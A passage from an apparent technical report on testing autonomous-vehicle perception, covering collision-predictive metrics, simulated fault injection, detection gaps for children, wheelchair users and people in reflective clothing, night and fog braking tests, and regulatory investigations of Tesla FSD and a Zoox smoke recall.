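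EPSM builds on an earlier score from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at a conference in 2020. That score included tracking and detection time, and it fell to zero if the system missed an object that would probably be fatal to hit. EPSM leaves out tracking and detection time because they correlate with its other parts. This makes it simpler but less suited to finding the lost tracking histories that contributed to several of the crashes described earlier.

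Putting the box for a correctly detected object in the wrong place can also be dangerous. Suppose the back of a lorry is 20 metres away. Boxes that place it at 18 and 22 metres are both wrong by 2 metres, but only the second makes the planner overestimate the room ahead. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards boxes that fully cover the object as seen from the car and whose near side is no farther away than the object's real near side. It also uses a version of overlap, called EC-IoU, that gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the car.

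At an intersection near Munich, adding roadside lidar to a car's own lidar raised mAP from 57 to 67%. When Liao and colleagues matched boxes by EC-IoU instead, mAP rose only from 55.1 to 55.8%. The roadside lidar helped the system find more objects, but the combined system tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

The researchers also used EC-IoU to train SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving network. Averaged over ten training runs, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, or about 30%, but its NDS also fell by about one point. They measured the collision rate on nuScenes recordings, in which other road users could not react to the planned path, so a "collision" means that the path crossed another road user's recorded position.

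### Injecting errors into a simulated vehicle

A more direct way to find out which errors cause collisions is to create them in a simulator and let the car respond. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h, and the car had to choose a safe gap. The researchers altered the list of objects passed to the control software in 9,661 runs and left only the usual sensor noise in the other 8,695.

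| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| All directions rotated | 2.52 |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Distances scaled wrongly | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Recognition errors, the study's term for missed vehicles, blind regions and ghosts together, had an odds ratio of 4.09 for collision. The car collided in slightly more than 1% of the runs without injected errors, so this ratio corresponds to a collision rate of about 5%. The group excludes mislabelled objects, so the result does not cover the kind of error that occurred in Tempe.

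The results depend strongly on the intersection. Rotating the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by about seven, while rotating it to the left had no clear effect. Removing the third vehicle from the list, or adding a ghost in its place, made collisions rarer. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

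Error rates of 1% and 5% did not significantly increase collisions either, but this result may not apply to a detector that misses 5% of images in clusters lasting half a second, because the tests did not include errors like that. In half of the test conditions, the software made a new decision about every 15 milliseconds on whether to inject an error, so at low rates most errors disappeared almost immediately. In the other half, it decided once per run, so at a 5% rate about 95% of the runs contained no injected error.

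In the motorway simulations described earlier, from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds caused collisions in 27.3% of runs and delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. In stop-and-go traffic, the car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, up from 2.3%.

### Perception error models

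A perception error model describes the errors that a particular system makes, so that a tester can inject realistic ones. It starts from the true positions of objects in a simulator, then removes some objects, moves others and changes their speeds to imitate the errors of the real sensors and software. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) explains that testers then don't need to simulate the sensors in detail, which makes it practical to run large numbers of tests.

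The model also has to reproduce the clustering of misses. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of missing a visible pedestrian if it detected her in the previous image, and an 80% chance if it missed her in the previous image. It misses her in about 4.8% of images overall, but the average gap, or run of consecutive misses, lasts five images, which is half a second at ten images per second. About 41% of gaps last at least five images. If misses were independent and occurred at the same average rate, only about 1 gap in 200,000 would last that long, so the simulation would almost never produce the long gaps that lead to collisions.

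The chance of an error also depends on the object's distance, its type and whether something partly hides it. Developers usually estimate these effects from recorded drives, so the model has little data on objects that rarely appear in them. Nascimento and colleagues also point out that some models only alter objects that exist in the simulator, so they never produce a detection of an object that isn't there.

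### Why a recording cannot show what happens next

Testing software on recorded sensor data is called open-loop testing, because the software's decisions don't affect the data that follows. In closed-loop testing, usually in a simulator, the car acts on its software's output and the scene changes in response.

Suppose a human driver sees a woman in the road and brakes. A tester later replays the recording through a new detector, which misses her for a second and then finds her. The later images come from a car that was already slowing down, so the detector appears to have found her in time. A car controlled by that detector would not have braked during that second, so it would have been closer to her when the detector found her.

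Replays can also exaggerate an error. The largest speed loss that Kaul and colleagues calculated for a single ghost car was 200 metres per second (720 km/h), more than any car could lose. That is equivalent to emergency braking throughout a 20-second recording in which the car never slowed down.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested small, deliberate shifts in the reported positions of vehicles, first on recordings and then in a closed-loop simulator. In the simulator, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the car's lane. Shifting that vehicle's reported position out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact.

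Closed-loop testing is slow, and its simulated sensors and road users may not behave like real ones. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues needed three days to test one detector by driving it through a simulator, but only four minutes to compute its scores from logged data. A developer can reasonably use scores to screen many detectors and then drive the best few in simulation.

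### Which score predicts collisions?

Schreier and colleagues connected 16 lidar detectors to the same simulated car and compared the detectors' scores with the number of collisions. Liao and colleagues cite a similar comparison from their earlier work. The table shows the strength of the correlations, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Measure | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
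|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| mAP with more weight on nearby objects | 0.96 | – |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 | – |
| NDS combined with the box-placement score | – | 0.93 |

In both studies, the best predictor was a standard score adjusted for danger. The unadjusted standard scores also did well, and in Schreier and colleagues' test they beat the planner-based measure. That measure was the average distance between two planned paths, which is simpler than PKL. It may have done worse because it counts a detour around a ghost the same as an equally large change that sends the car towards a real pedestrian.

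The ranking is still uncertain. The correlation of 0.96 comes from only 16 detectors, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.87 and 0.98, which overlaps with the range for ordinary mAP. Half of the 16 were early versions of the other half, saved midway through training, and predicting that a half-trained detector will lead to more crashes is easier than choosing between two good ones. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with PKL. PKL and mAP ranked the full set of challenge entries similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among the best detectors. The choice of score therefore matters most when a developer is choosing between detectors that are good enough to deploy.

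Both comparisons used simulated collisions. To validate a score against real ones, a researcher could compute it for the ten seconds before each crash or near miss in a fleet, and for many uneventful drives on similar roads. People who do not know how each drive ended would have to label the objects that were actually present, and the researcher would have to fix the score's weights in advance. Crashes in which the car perceived everything correctly would need separate treatment, since a perception score should not be expected to predict them.

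Suppose a score flags 10% of uneventful drives. If it has no predictive value, it should also flag about 3 of 30 perception-related crashes, so flagging 15 would be strong evidence that it predicts them. Thirty such crashes may be more than any one company has, so several companies would probably have to pool their logs. The test would also have to include collisions in which another driver hit a car that had braked for an object that wasn't there. Otherwise, it would favour scores that ignore false detections.

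## Testing in bad visibility and on people and objects rarely seen in training

A perception score may predict collisions well on average even if the vehicle fails to detect most people in one condition. An assessor therefore has to divide the operating domain into conditions and test the vehicle in each.

### Why an average hides the worst condition

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from Europe and the United States. The table shows the average share of people the detectors missed.

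| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |

The detectors missed about 24% of people overall. Children made up only 2.9% of all the people, so even missing every child would have raised the miss rate only to 26%.

An assessor can find such weak spots by listing the conditions that matter and testing combinations of them. A list with five kinds of people (adults, children, cyclists, wheelchair users and road workers in reflective clothing), four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three degrees of concealment gives 180 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of people requires testing it on about 300 different people without a miss, so testing every combination this thoroughly would require about 54,000 people.

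A common shortcut is to test every pair of conditions together at least once, which takes only 20 of the 180 combinations. Changing one condition at a time takes even fewer tests, but it can miss serious failures. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report from the American motoring organisation AAA, describes a Honda Accord that stopped for a dummy in high-visibility clothing in all five daytime runs but hit the same dummy at full speed in all five runs at night. Testing the clothing only by day would have missed this failure.

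An assessor also needs enough people in each combination. Only 71 of the children in Li and colleagues' images appeared at night, so a single detector's miss rate for them is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. A developer that cannot show acceptable results for a combination can exclude it from the operating domain, although this is much harder to do for children than for snow.

### Night, fog and failing sensors

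The camera detectors missed adults twice as often in the dark. The lidar detector in Guo and colleagues' test also scored much lower at night, even though lidar doesn't need daylight, probably because the night scenes contained fewer and different objects. Testers can therefore compare day and night fairly only if they match the scenes by type of object, distance and how much of each object is hidden.

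*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* avoids this problem by using a simulator, which can change the weather while keeping the scene the same. It describes how five camera-based models responded to a stop sign. Fog and low sun reduced their performance most, and partly covering the sign in bad weather reduced it further. The car passes the test if the models' average confidence is high enough while the car still has room to stop. Rain makes the test harder to pass because it makes the sign harder to see and increases the distance the car needs to stop.

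These results cover one kind of object and one kind of sensor. The models were trained on general photographs, not driving scenes, and the researchers used real recordings only for a qualitative check.

For fog, a tester can estimate the effect on cameras and lidar with a standard formula. If V is the visibility in metres, an object at distance d keeps this share of its contrast in a camera image:

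contrast remaining = e^(−3d/V)

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the share of its signal that gets through is roughly e^(−6d/V). The table applies both formulas to fog with a visibility of 100 metres, at the wet-road stopping distances calculated earlier.

| Distance | Camera contrast remaining | Lidar signal remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m (25 mph) | 53% | 28% |
| 61 m (45 mph) | 16% | 3% |
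| 138 m (70 mph) | 2% | 0.03% |

At the longest of these distances, radar may be the only sensor still working. But the formulas describe only the signal, so finding out how much of it a detector needs requires testing.

Sensor faults need their own tests, such as deleting lidar points, freezing a camera image or blurring it to imitate a dirty or badly focused lens. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested programs that identify types of wheelchair so that an automated vehicle can accommodate the user. The programs did well on clean images but much worse on strongly blurred ones. The test method is the same for programs that help vehicles avoid pedestrians, although this study was about serving passengers.

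### Artificial weather and recorded weather

Most collections of street images contain little bad weather. Li and colleagues had 5,933 images with labelled pedestrians, of which only 277 were clearly rainy. They could not tell whether it was raining in another 1,856, and they had too few images of fog or snow to test either.

Testers often fill this gap by adding simulated weather to clear recordings. A program adds fog to an image by using the formula above to reduce the contrast of each point according to its distance, then mixing in the fog's colour. The tester then has clear and foggy versions of the same street, so any change in the detector's output comes from the fog. The labels stay accurate because people drew them on the clear image.

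Artificial weather usually leaves out some of what real weather does. Rain puts drops on the lens, makes the road reflect headlights and throws up spray behind lorries. People also look different in the rain because they put up hoods and umbrellas. If a vehicle has several sensors, the program that adds the weather has to change the camera, lidar and radar data consistently, or the test will create inconsistencies between the sensors' data that real rain would not. Li and colleagues decided against generated images because such images can look unnatural.

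Recordings of bad weather include all these effects, but people can label only the pedestrians they can see. If fog hides a woman in a camera image, nobody labels her, and the detector's failure to find her does not count as a miss. The detector then appears to work better in thick fog than it does. Testers can avoid this by recording people's positions separately, for example by having volunteers carry satellite positioning receivers.

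Artificial weather is useful for searching many scenes for weaknesses, and recordings made in real weather are useful for checking the results. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in artificial rain but 25% in real rain of the same intensity, the artificial rain is too easy, and a good result in it is weak evidence that the detector will work in real rain.

### Emergency braking on the test track

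Track tests of automatic emergency braking measure the performance of the whole system, from sensors to brakes. They usually involve ordinary cars with a human driver, most of which rely on cameras and radar, so the results are of little use for judging how well a robotaxi with lidar detects people at night. They do show how much clothing and lighting can affect performance.

AAA drove four cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that crossed the road at walking speed. At night the cars used low beams, and there was no street lighting. The table shows how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy.

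| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

When the dummy wore ordinary clothing at night, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs. In AAA's 2019 test, earlier versions of the same models hit the dummy in all 16 runs without braking or giving a warning. This is a large improvement, but five runs per car are too few to establish reliability. Even if a car avoided the dummy in all five runs, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds at least 55% of the time.

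AAA also recorded when each car warned its driver, which helps to separate failures to perceive from failures to act. In daylight, the Tesla warned the driver 24 to 27 metres from the dummy in ordinary clothing in every run but never applied its brakes. In three runs, the car slowed just enough to avoid contact after the driver released the accelerator. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The car had evidently detected something in its path, so earlier braking would have helped, but a better detector probably would not.

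The Malibu's problem looks more like late detection. By day it warned the driver 17 to 20 metres from the dummy in ordinary clothing, but at night it warned at 9 to 15 metres or not at all. The Accord gave no warning in two of the night runs with ordinary clothing and in all five with high-visibility clothing. That suggests missed detections, but only the software's internal logs could confirm this.

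The difference between two successes and none could be chance, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, makes it more credible that the difference is real. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three 2023 car models at 25 mph with a dummy in four outfits. One outfit had reflective strips on the limbs and joints, arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with low beams.

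| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips, and more light did not always help. The third car, a Subaru Forester, slowed by 82% in one run and stopped in time in all the others, so the problem is solvable. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the other cars' sensors, but the cause is unknown.

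The CR-V had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating for night-time braking. The dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating may not apply to people in other clothes.

A larger study by Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, used 5,894 track runs with 212 vehicles. On average, the cars could brake in time from speeds of up to 67 km/h by day or at night with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h at night with low beams. High beams nearly removed the difference between day and night, so the main problem was too little light. But the researchers excluded runs in which the car did not brake, so both speeds overestimate what drivers can rely on.

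Crash records show a similar pattern. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with these systems, but no difference at night on roads without street lights. The study covered older cars, and the 2025 track tests suggest that newer ones should do better.

Test programmes have since become stricter. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy at every speed with both low and high beams in the first night test. The current test has ten scenarios, and Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* reports that the only daytime scenario is a child running out from behind a parked car. IIHS (2026) now requires a "good" result in this test for its top safety award, which 45 models had earned by March.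 The 2026 Mazda CX-5 joined them in July, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). The award is good evidence that Mazda has improved the car's braking for pedestrians, but it doesn't show that the car now brakes for people wearing reflective strips unless the test includes them.

Headlights are part of the perception system when a camera depends on them. IIHS rated 46% of the headlight systems on 2026 models as good. An assessor should test a car with the worst headlights offered on that model.

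### Children, skin tone and posture

The study by Li and colleagues is the best-known comparison of detection rates between groups of people. The researchers tested eight detectors, of which four recognise many kinds of object (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four were built specifically for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). They labelled the age of 20,115 people and the gender of 16,070 in four sets of images, and used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513 people in the American set. They counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible.

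The detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gaps. Faster R-CNN missed 26.1% of children, five times the rate for adults (5.2%), while PRNet missed 61.3% of children and 44.7% of adults.

The results for skin tone changed between versions of the study. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* repeats the widely reported early finding that detection was 7.52% more accurate for people with light skin. In the revised version, the average gap was 0.44 percentage points and not statistically significant. Three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The revised results are weak evidence for a general skin-tone gap, but only 789 of the people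 had dark skin, and all the images came from the United States.

The detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Women's shorter average height is unlikely to fully explain the gap at night, because the height difference is the same by day. Differences in clothing might contribute.

More recent work adds posture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, which covers about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, includes three versions of YOLOv12, a detector from 2025. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, these were the average differences in miss rate across all eight detectors that *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested:

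| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together rather than apart or bent | +6.8 points |
| Arms straight rather than bent | +4.9 points |
| Seen from the side rather than from behind | +6.3 points |
| Seen from the side rather than from the front | +3.0 points |
| A joint of the lower body hidden | +21.1 points |
| A joint of the upper body hidden | +12.2 points |
| Part of the head hidden | +4.7 points |

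Some of these gaps affect the people a car most needs to detect. A person crossing the road usually appears from the side, and parked cars often hide the legs of someone about to step out from between them.

### Size, darkness or missing training data?

Developers need to know what causes a gap in detection to choose the right fix. If children are hard to detect because they are small, a sharper camera may help. If the training data includes too few children, the detector needs more examples of them.

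Li and colleagues' results suggest that darkness is not the main reason for the age gap, which was 22 points by day and 25 at night. They consider size a likely cause, because children and undetected people both tended to have small bounding boxes, but this doesn't show how much of the gap size explains. A tester could find out by comparing children and adults who appear equally tall in the image, such as a 1.1-metre child 20 metres away and a 1.7-metre adult 31 metres away. If the gap disappears, size explains it, and any remaining gap may come from training data or body shape. For safety, though, the comparison that matters is at equal distance, because the car needs the same room to stop for both.

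Small size does not explain the gaps between postures, however. When *Beyond Overall Accuracy* repeated its analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, those gaps hardly changed.

Children are rare in training data. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six widely used image collections. About 1% were children under 14, and less than 1% used wheelchairs or devices such as scooters. People with dark skin made up 12% and 18% of those labelled in the two collections recorded at least partly in the United States, and a much smaller share in the others. The researchers selected people with larger bounding boxes, which may have excluded some children. Their five annotators also often disagreed about skin tone, so small gaps between skin-tone groups are hard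 to measure reliably.

In the posture study, the detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common, so rarity does not explain every failure. Extra training can also narrow one gap while widening another. Training the smaller YOLOv12 model on street images of pedestrians reduced the effect of a hidden left ankle from 33 to 21 points, but the gap between side and rear views grew from 4 to 8 points. An assessor should therefore repeat the tests for every group after each retraining.

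### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, provide some evidence that wheelchair users are not inherently hard to detect once a system has learned from enough examples. They filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the images. For the best overall detector, average precision at an overlap of 0.5 was 89% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66% for people without mobility aids and 16% for cane users.

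The detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, which lowered the score for this group but would still make a car brake. The mislabelling could matter for predicting how fast they will cross. Tracking was a more serious problem. In one test video, the most accurate combination of detector and tracker split 35 real tracks into 451. Each new track starts without a history, and something similar happened to the woman in Tempe whenever her label changed.

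The volunteers were students who did not normally use mobility aids, filmed on a single day from a pole 4 metres high. Results could be considerably worse from a car's lower viewpoint, among traffic and with real users. Other collections have similar limits. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one that has more than 17,000 images, but all are from indoor settings such as hospitals.

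### Do the tested detectors resemble deployed ones?

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued in The Next Web (2023) that carmakers' systems probably have the same weaknesses, because manufacturers typically build on the same open-source software. Li and colleagues note that Apollo, an autonomous driving system, uses detectors from the YOLO family.

Results would probably differ in a deployed vehicle. The tested detectors, mostly designs several years old, judged single camera images. A robotaxi can track a child through many images and may also detect her by lidar. Its developer has much more training data and can search it for examples of children. But small children are also harder for lidar to detect, because they return fewer laser points.

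The studies are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how often a particular car will miss a child. An assessor can ask the developer what share of children, wheelchair users and people in other groups the complete system was not tracking reliably by the time the car had to brake. A developer that has never measured this cannot claim that its system is as safe for them as for other people.

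### The long tail of rare objects

Wheelchair users are rare in the data, but developers know they exist. Other things on the road are so unusual that nobody thinks to test for them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual object or event, such as a mattress in the lane or a person in a costume, and a car encounters each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The car would then encounter one of them about every 1,000 miles. This large set of individually rare cases is called the long tail.

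After 50 million miles, a fleet would have met more than 99% of these kinds. But suppose there are also 100,000 rarer kinds, each of which appears once in a billion miles. A car would meet one of these about every 10,000 miles. After 200 million miles, roughly what Waymo's cars had driven by February 2026, a fleet would still not have met 82% of them. If it drove another million miles the following week, it would meet about 80 new kinds.

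A developer can estimate its own position from its records:

chance that the next unusual object is of a new kind ≈ kinds met exactly once / all unusual encounters

In the example, the fleet would have encountered the rarer kinds about 20,000 times, and about 16,400 kinds would have appeared exactly once. Dividing the second number by the first again gives 82%. The result depends on how finely the developer sorts objects into kinds. It also doesn't measure danger, since a car may safely avoid a mattress that it has labelled as a box.

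### Four ways to deal with rare objects

The most direct remedy is to add training examples, but collecting them by ordinary driving is slow. Gathering 1,000 examples of something that appears once in 10 million miles would take 10 billion miles of driving. Developers can instead search their fleet's recordings for unusual scenes or stage them, as Liu and colleagues did with mobility aids. Both methods work best for things they already know to look for.

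Synthetic scenes are much cheaper. A developer can place a virtual wheelchair user in a thousand positions and lighting conditions, with exact labels. *WheelPose* (2024) describes a program that uses recorded human movement and a game engine to generate images of wheelchair users. Training existing models on these images made them better at detecting wheelchair users and estimating their posture. But a model can learn features that exist only in the artificial images, and *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* warns that synthetic data can make real-world performance worse. The final test should use real images, because a model trained and tested on scenes from the same generator may do well only on those scenes.

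Large pretrained vision models are first trained on a much broader collection of images, often with written descriptions. Some can search a scene for objects described in words, including ones that no driving data set has labelled. Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence that broad training helps, since the general detectors missed 5% to 14% of adults while the pedestrian-specific ones missed 34% to 45%. But the two groups also differed in design, and all eight detectors were much smaller than today's large models. Internet photographs also tend to show objects close up and in good light, so a model that recognises a horse in a photograph may still miss one 60 metres away at night.

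In the fourth approach, occupancy prediction, the software divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates the probability that each contains something solid, before trying to identify what it is. A grid that reaches 40 metres in every horizontal direction and is 6.4 metres high has 640,000 cubes with sides of 40 centimetres. Developers can create much of the training data automatically by combining lidar points from successive moments, without having to label every object. The planner can then avoid a filled cube even if the software has no label for its contents.

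Occupancy prediction reduces the dependence on labels, but it has limits:

- A grid that ends at 40 metres is too short for a car at 45 mph on a wet road, which needs 61 metres to stop. Extending it to 80 metres quadruples the number of cubes.
- A plank 10 centimetres thick fills only a quarter of a cube's height, so the software may treat the cube as empty. Halving the sides of the cubes would help but would make eight times as many.
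- A filled cube may contain a rock or a plastic bag, and braking hard for every bag would cause dangerous stops.
- The network learns from examples too, so it can miss an unfamiliar shape. If its training data came from lidar, it may also miss objects that reflect little laser light.

The software also needs to estimate how each filled cube is moving. In Tempe, a static grid would have shown something solid in the next lane, which would not have been enough to make the car brake. If the grid had also recorded the woman's steady sideways movement, the software could have predicted the danger without classifying her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle.

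These methods work best together, and an assessor can test the combination by having a familiar object left out of the training data. For example, the developer removes every image of wheelchairs, retrains the system, and drives the car towards a dummy in a wheelchair on a test track. If the car still stops, that is some evidence that it will also stop for objects nobody thought to include in the training data. Avoiding the dummy should count as a success even if the car misidentifies the wheelchair. The test should also include harmless objects, such as empty bags, because otherwise a car that stops for everything would pass.

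## Checking whether the system notices that it cannot see or does not know

No test programme covers every condition and object, so a vehicle also has to detect when its perception is unreliable. Perception can become unreliable for three reasons, and each needs its own check.

| Problem | Example | What to check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded sensor | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | Whether the sensor still picks up things that should be there | Slow down to suit the remaining range |
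| Ambiguous scene | A woman pushing a bicycle could be a pedestrian or a cyclist | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy | Plan for both possibilities |
| Unfamiliar object | A sofa lies in the lane | Whether the input resembles the training data | Keep clear of it without waiting for a label |

A confidence score alone can't reveal every case in which the system cannot see or does not know. If bright light dazzles a camera, the system may detect nothing, which leaves no score to examine. An unfamiliar object may get a high score for the wrong label, because the network can assign only the labels it was trained on.

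### Telling a blinded camera from an empty road

A camera pointing at an empty road and a camera blinded by the sun can both produce an empty list of objects. Degradation detection has to tell these cases apart using evidence other than that list. It can measure image contrast, or look for a patch that stays the same while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. It can also check whether a road sign on the map appears where it should. If radar is tracking a lorry 80 metres ahead and the camera detector reports nothing there, the camera may be at fault.

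The most useful result is the distance at which the system can still detect people. On a wet road, with the same half-second delay as in the earlier calculations, a car that can detect people 30 metres away can stop for them from about 30 mph. At 10 metres the limit is about 16 mph. A "degraded" signal alone gives the planner no basis for choosing between these speeds.

### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

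Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver assistance system that relies on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported that crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day.

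By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, still with one death. According to NHTSA's 2026 summary under the same title, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both perception and the check on it failed.

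Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Nine crashes are too few to show how often the degradation detection fails. When an alert prompts a driver to take over in time, there is no crash to report, so the investigation mostly covers failures. But Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of miles driven in poor visibility, which is much harder to establish than total mileage.

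On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection, and is examining six more incidents.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks many of the questions that any assessor should ask:

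- How much time passes between the moment an obscured area comes into view, the moment the system recognises it, and the alert to the driver?
- How far away can the system detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare?
- Why did a 2024 update change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime?
- Did changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility also increase missed detections?

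Tesla disputes that glare is a serious problem for its cameras. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Elon Musk says that glare "does not blind the camera" because the software uses direct photon counts. Cameras normally process the sensor's raw readings into a picture for people to view, which can wash out the area around the sun. Tesla's software bypasses that processing. Musk added that the cars can see in fog as well as people, and probably slightly better than the average person.

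The explanation for glare is plausible, since raw readings can preserve differences in brightness that a processed picture loses. But raw readings cannot restore detail where the sensor has received more light than it can measure, or contrast that fog removed before the light reached the lens. A car that sees about as well as a person in fog still has to slow down, as a careful person would.

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, in Tesla's manual, warns that poor visibility, including direct sun and fog, can significantly degrade performance, and requires drivers to be fully attentive at all times. NHTSA's letter quotes 15 public statements that may give drivers a different impression, including Musk's reply that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

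The letter set a deadline of 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and the driver alerts. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as continuing. NHTSA has not announced a recall or a final finding.

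### The robotaxi that drove into smoke

A vehicle that has other sensors besides cameras still needs degradation detection. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty robotaxis came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene not yet closed off with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. Nobody was hurt.

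Zoox recalled all 105 affected vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The company found no other event of this kind. It used operational measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires until it released new software on 15 July. The description of the cause in the filing is blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software failed to recognise the smoke or recognised it and responded too late.

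Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US auto safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services. Smoke reduces visibility as fog does, but it also suggests that firefighters may be on the road ahead, which is a reason to stay out of it even if some sensors can still see through it.

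### Testing whether 90% confidence means 90% accuracy

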